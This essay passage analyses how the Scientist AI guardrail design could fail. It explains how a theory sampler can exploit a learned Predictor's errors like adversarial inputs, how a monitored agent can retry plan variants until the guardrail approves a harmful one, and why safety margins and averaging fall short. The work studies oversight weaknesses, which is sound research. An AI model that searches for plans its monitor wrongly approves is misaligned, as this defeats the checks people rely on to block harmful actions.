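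Now suppose $Q$ gives the statement a probability of 99.6% because it overrates the breakdown theory. The explanation then implies a risk of 0.17%, which matches the direct answer. In general, any answers computed from the misled sampler's distribution are consistent with one another, because that distribution, the posterior multiplied by $e^{\varepsilon}$ and rescaled, is a valid probability distribution.

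The error becomes visible only when a check connects the theory's score to the data. Suppose the Explainer spelled out all the unstated variables $z$ of the breakdown theory, and $Q$ gave the correct probability $P(D, z \mid T)$ for each complete setting. One could then draw settings from $Q(z \mid D, T)$ and average $P(D, z \mid T)/Q(z \mid D, T)$. The expected average is at most the true likelihood, so with enough draws the average would fall below the score of an overrated theory. This supports the paper's claim that, in principle, an exploited score has to be inconsistent with something.

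In the 2026 design, however, the Explainer samples only a small set of statements, and $Q$ has to account for the rest. If $Q$ makes the same error in accounting for them, the check can pass. Similarly, Kucharský et al. found that self-consistency training no longer helped when a network supplied the likelihood as well as the posterior.

Another advantage of explanations is that people can read them. If the guardrail approves the compound because the compound supposedly breaks down at once, a chemist can test whether it does. A guardrail that returned only a number would give people much less to check. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that if $Q$ explained the data by a hidden malicious agent, people could discover this by querying $Q$ for its explanations.

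### Sampled theories as adversarial inputs

LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, describes the system as "a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator". Neutral means the estimator has no stake in what its answers bring about. But to hold the generator accountable, the estimator must also be accurate on the theories the generator proposes.

An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen because it makes a network give a wrong answer. Attackers often find such inputs by querying the network many times and keeping what works. A theory sampler also queries its scoring network as often as its developers allow, and learns to produce high-scoring theories. Some of these score highly only because the network is wrong about them, so they can have the same effect as adversarial inputs.

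The sampler can exploit the network's errors without having a goal. Suppose one in a million random additions to a theory makes the network greatly overrate it. A program that scored ten million random additions and kept the highest-scoring ones would find about ten of these without learning anything. A trained sampler finds them faster because it generalises from those it has already found. Consequence-invariant training does not prevent this, because the score depends only on the prior, the fixed dataset and the network.

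The authors' accuracy argument does address confident mistakes. Given a tolerance $\rho$, they count a failure when $Q$ gives a probability below $\rho/2$ and the exact posterior gives one above $\rho$, or the equivalent near certainty. With $\rho = 5\%$, the error about the cleaning compound is a failure, because $Q$ gives 0.17%, which is below 2.5%, and the exact posterior gives 6.7%, which is above 5%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues, provided that $Q$ converges to the posterior on the queries it receives in deployment.

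They add that after finite training $Q$ may still be overconfident on rare queries. If these are one in a million, ordinary questions will seldom hit them, but a search that favours high scores could find them constantly. The proof formally covers such a search, because it defines the deployment queries as those produced by whatever process selects them. But it also assumes that $Q$ converges on those queries, which already rules out persistent exploitation.

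Bengio and colleagues leave adversarial queries outside the scope of the safety argument, though they expect the design to resist some attacks. The design treats outside text as a record that someone wrote it, so the Predictor needn't treat an instruction hidden in a document as a command. This doesn't protect against the Explainer's own proposals, because $Q$ has to evaluate those as hypotheses about the world.

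For finite computation in general, they rely on safety margins, abstention and averaging over several explanations. Averaging reduces random variation between explanations, but not errors they all share. A margin can help if it is as large as the error. If $Q$ is within 0.5 percentage points of the exact posterior on nearly all test queries, the guardrail can add 0.5 points to every estimate. This raises the estimate for the compound to 0.67%, which is still below the 1% limit, so the guardrail approves it. A margin of 6.5 points would have stopped the compound, but it would also have stopped every other action because the margin alone exceeds the limit.

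The monitored agent can also search for plans that the guardrail will approve. If the guardrail wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 100 variants of a harmful plan will get at least one approved 63% of the time. This can happen without any intent to deceive if the agent revises each rejected plan until one passes.

The same difficulty would arise if developers built an agent from the Predictor. In an April 2026 interview with podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio described this as the next step after the guardrail. The system would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, and base its behaviour on those estimates. Suppose 1,000 actions are equally good and the Predictor's errors in log-odds have a standard deviation of 1. The action with the highest estimate would be overrated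 by about 3.2 nats on average. Bengio said that a modified training method would give the agent the same kind of guarantees as the Predictor.

### What critics have said

Most criticism of the Scientist AI concerns problems other than errors in a learned likelihood. For example, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that even a Scientist AI more powerful than the system it checks may fail to detect all dangerous outputs, a result close to the guardrail problem.

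Wiblin reports that other critics doubt whether the approach would be as technically solid in practice, and worry that it might arrive too late to matter because frontier AI is advancing so fast. The first doubt could include exploited scores, though Wiblin doesn't mention them. Bengio replied that the stakes justify trying several approaches even if none is guaranteed to work. He also called it foolish to put all the money into one approach, such as patching current systems with monitors that "we don't trust".

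The designers come closest to raising the issue. Their 2025 warning about false treasures concerns optimisation against an overconfident world model. In their 2026 paper, they consider a Predictor that gives too much weight to the explanation that a hidden malicious agent produced the data, and they count this among the coordinated errors that should be rare. They don't discuss a sampler that finds overrated theories because it trains on the Predictor's scores.

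In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the design, Bengio argued that people can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it has internally learned. He thought the system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. The guardrail in the waterworks example doesn't lie either, but its confident estimate is wrong by a factor of almost 40.

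*AI Safety* (2026) supports the Scientist AI but treats it as one layer of a larger system, alongside independent verification and operational controls. The verification could catch an exploited score if it didn't rely on the network that produced the score. At the waterworks, for example, operators could test the compound on a sample of old pipe before the agent adds it to the supply.
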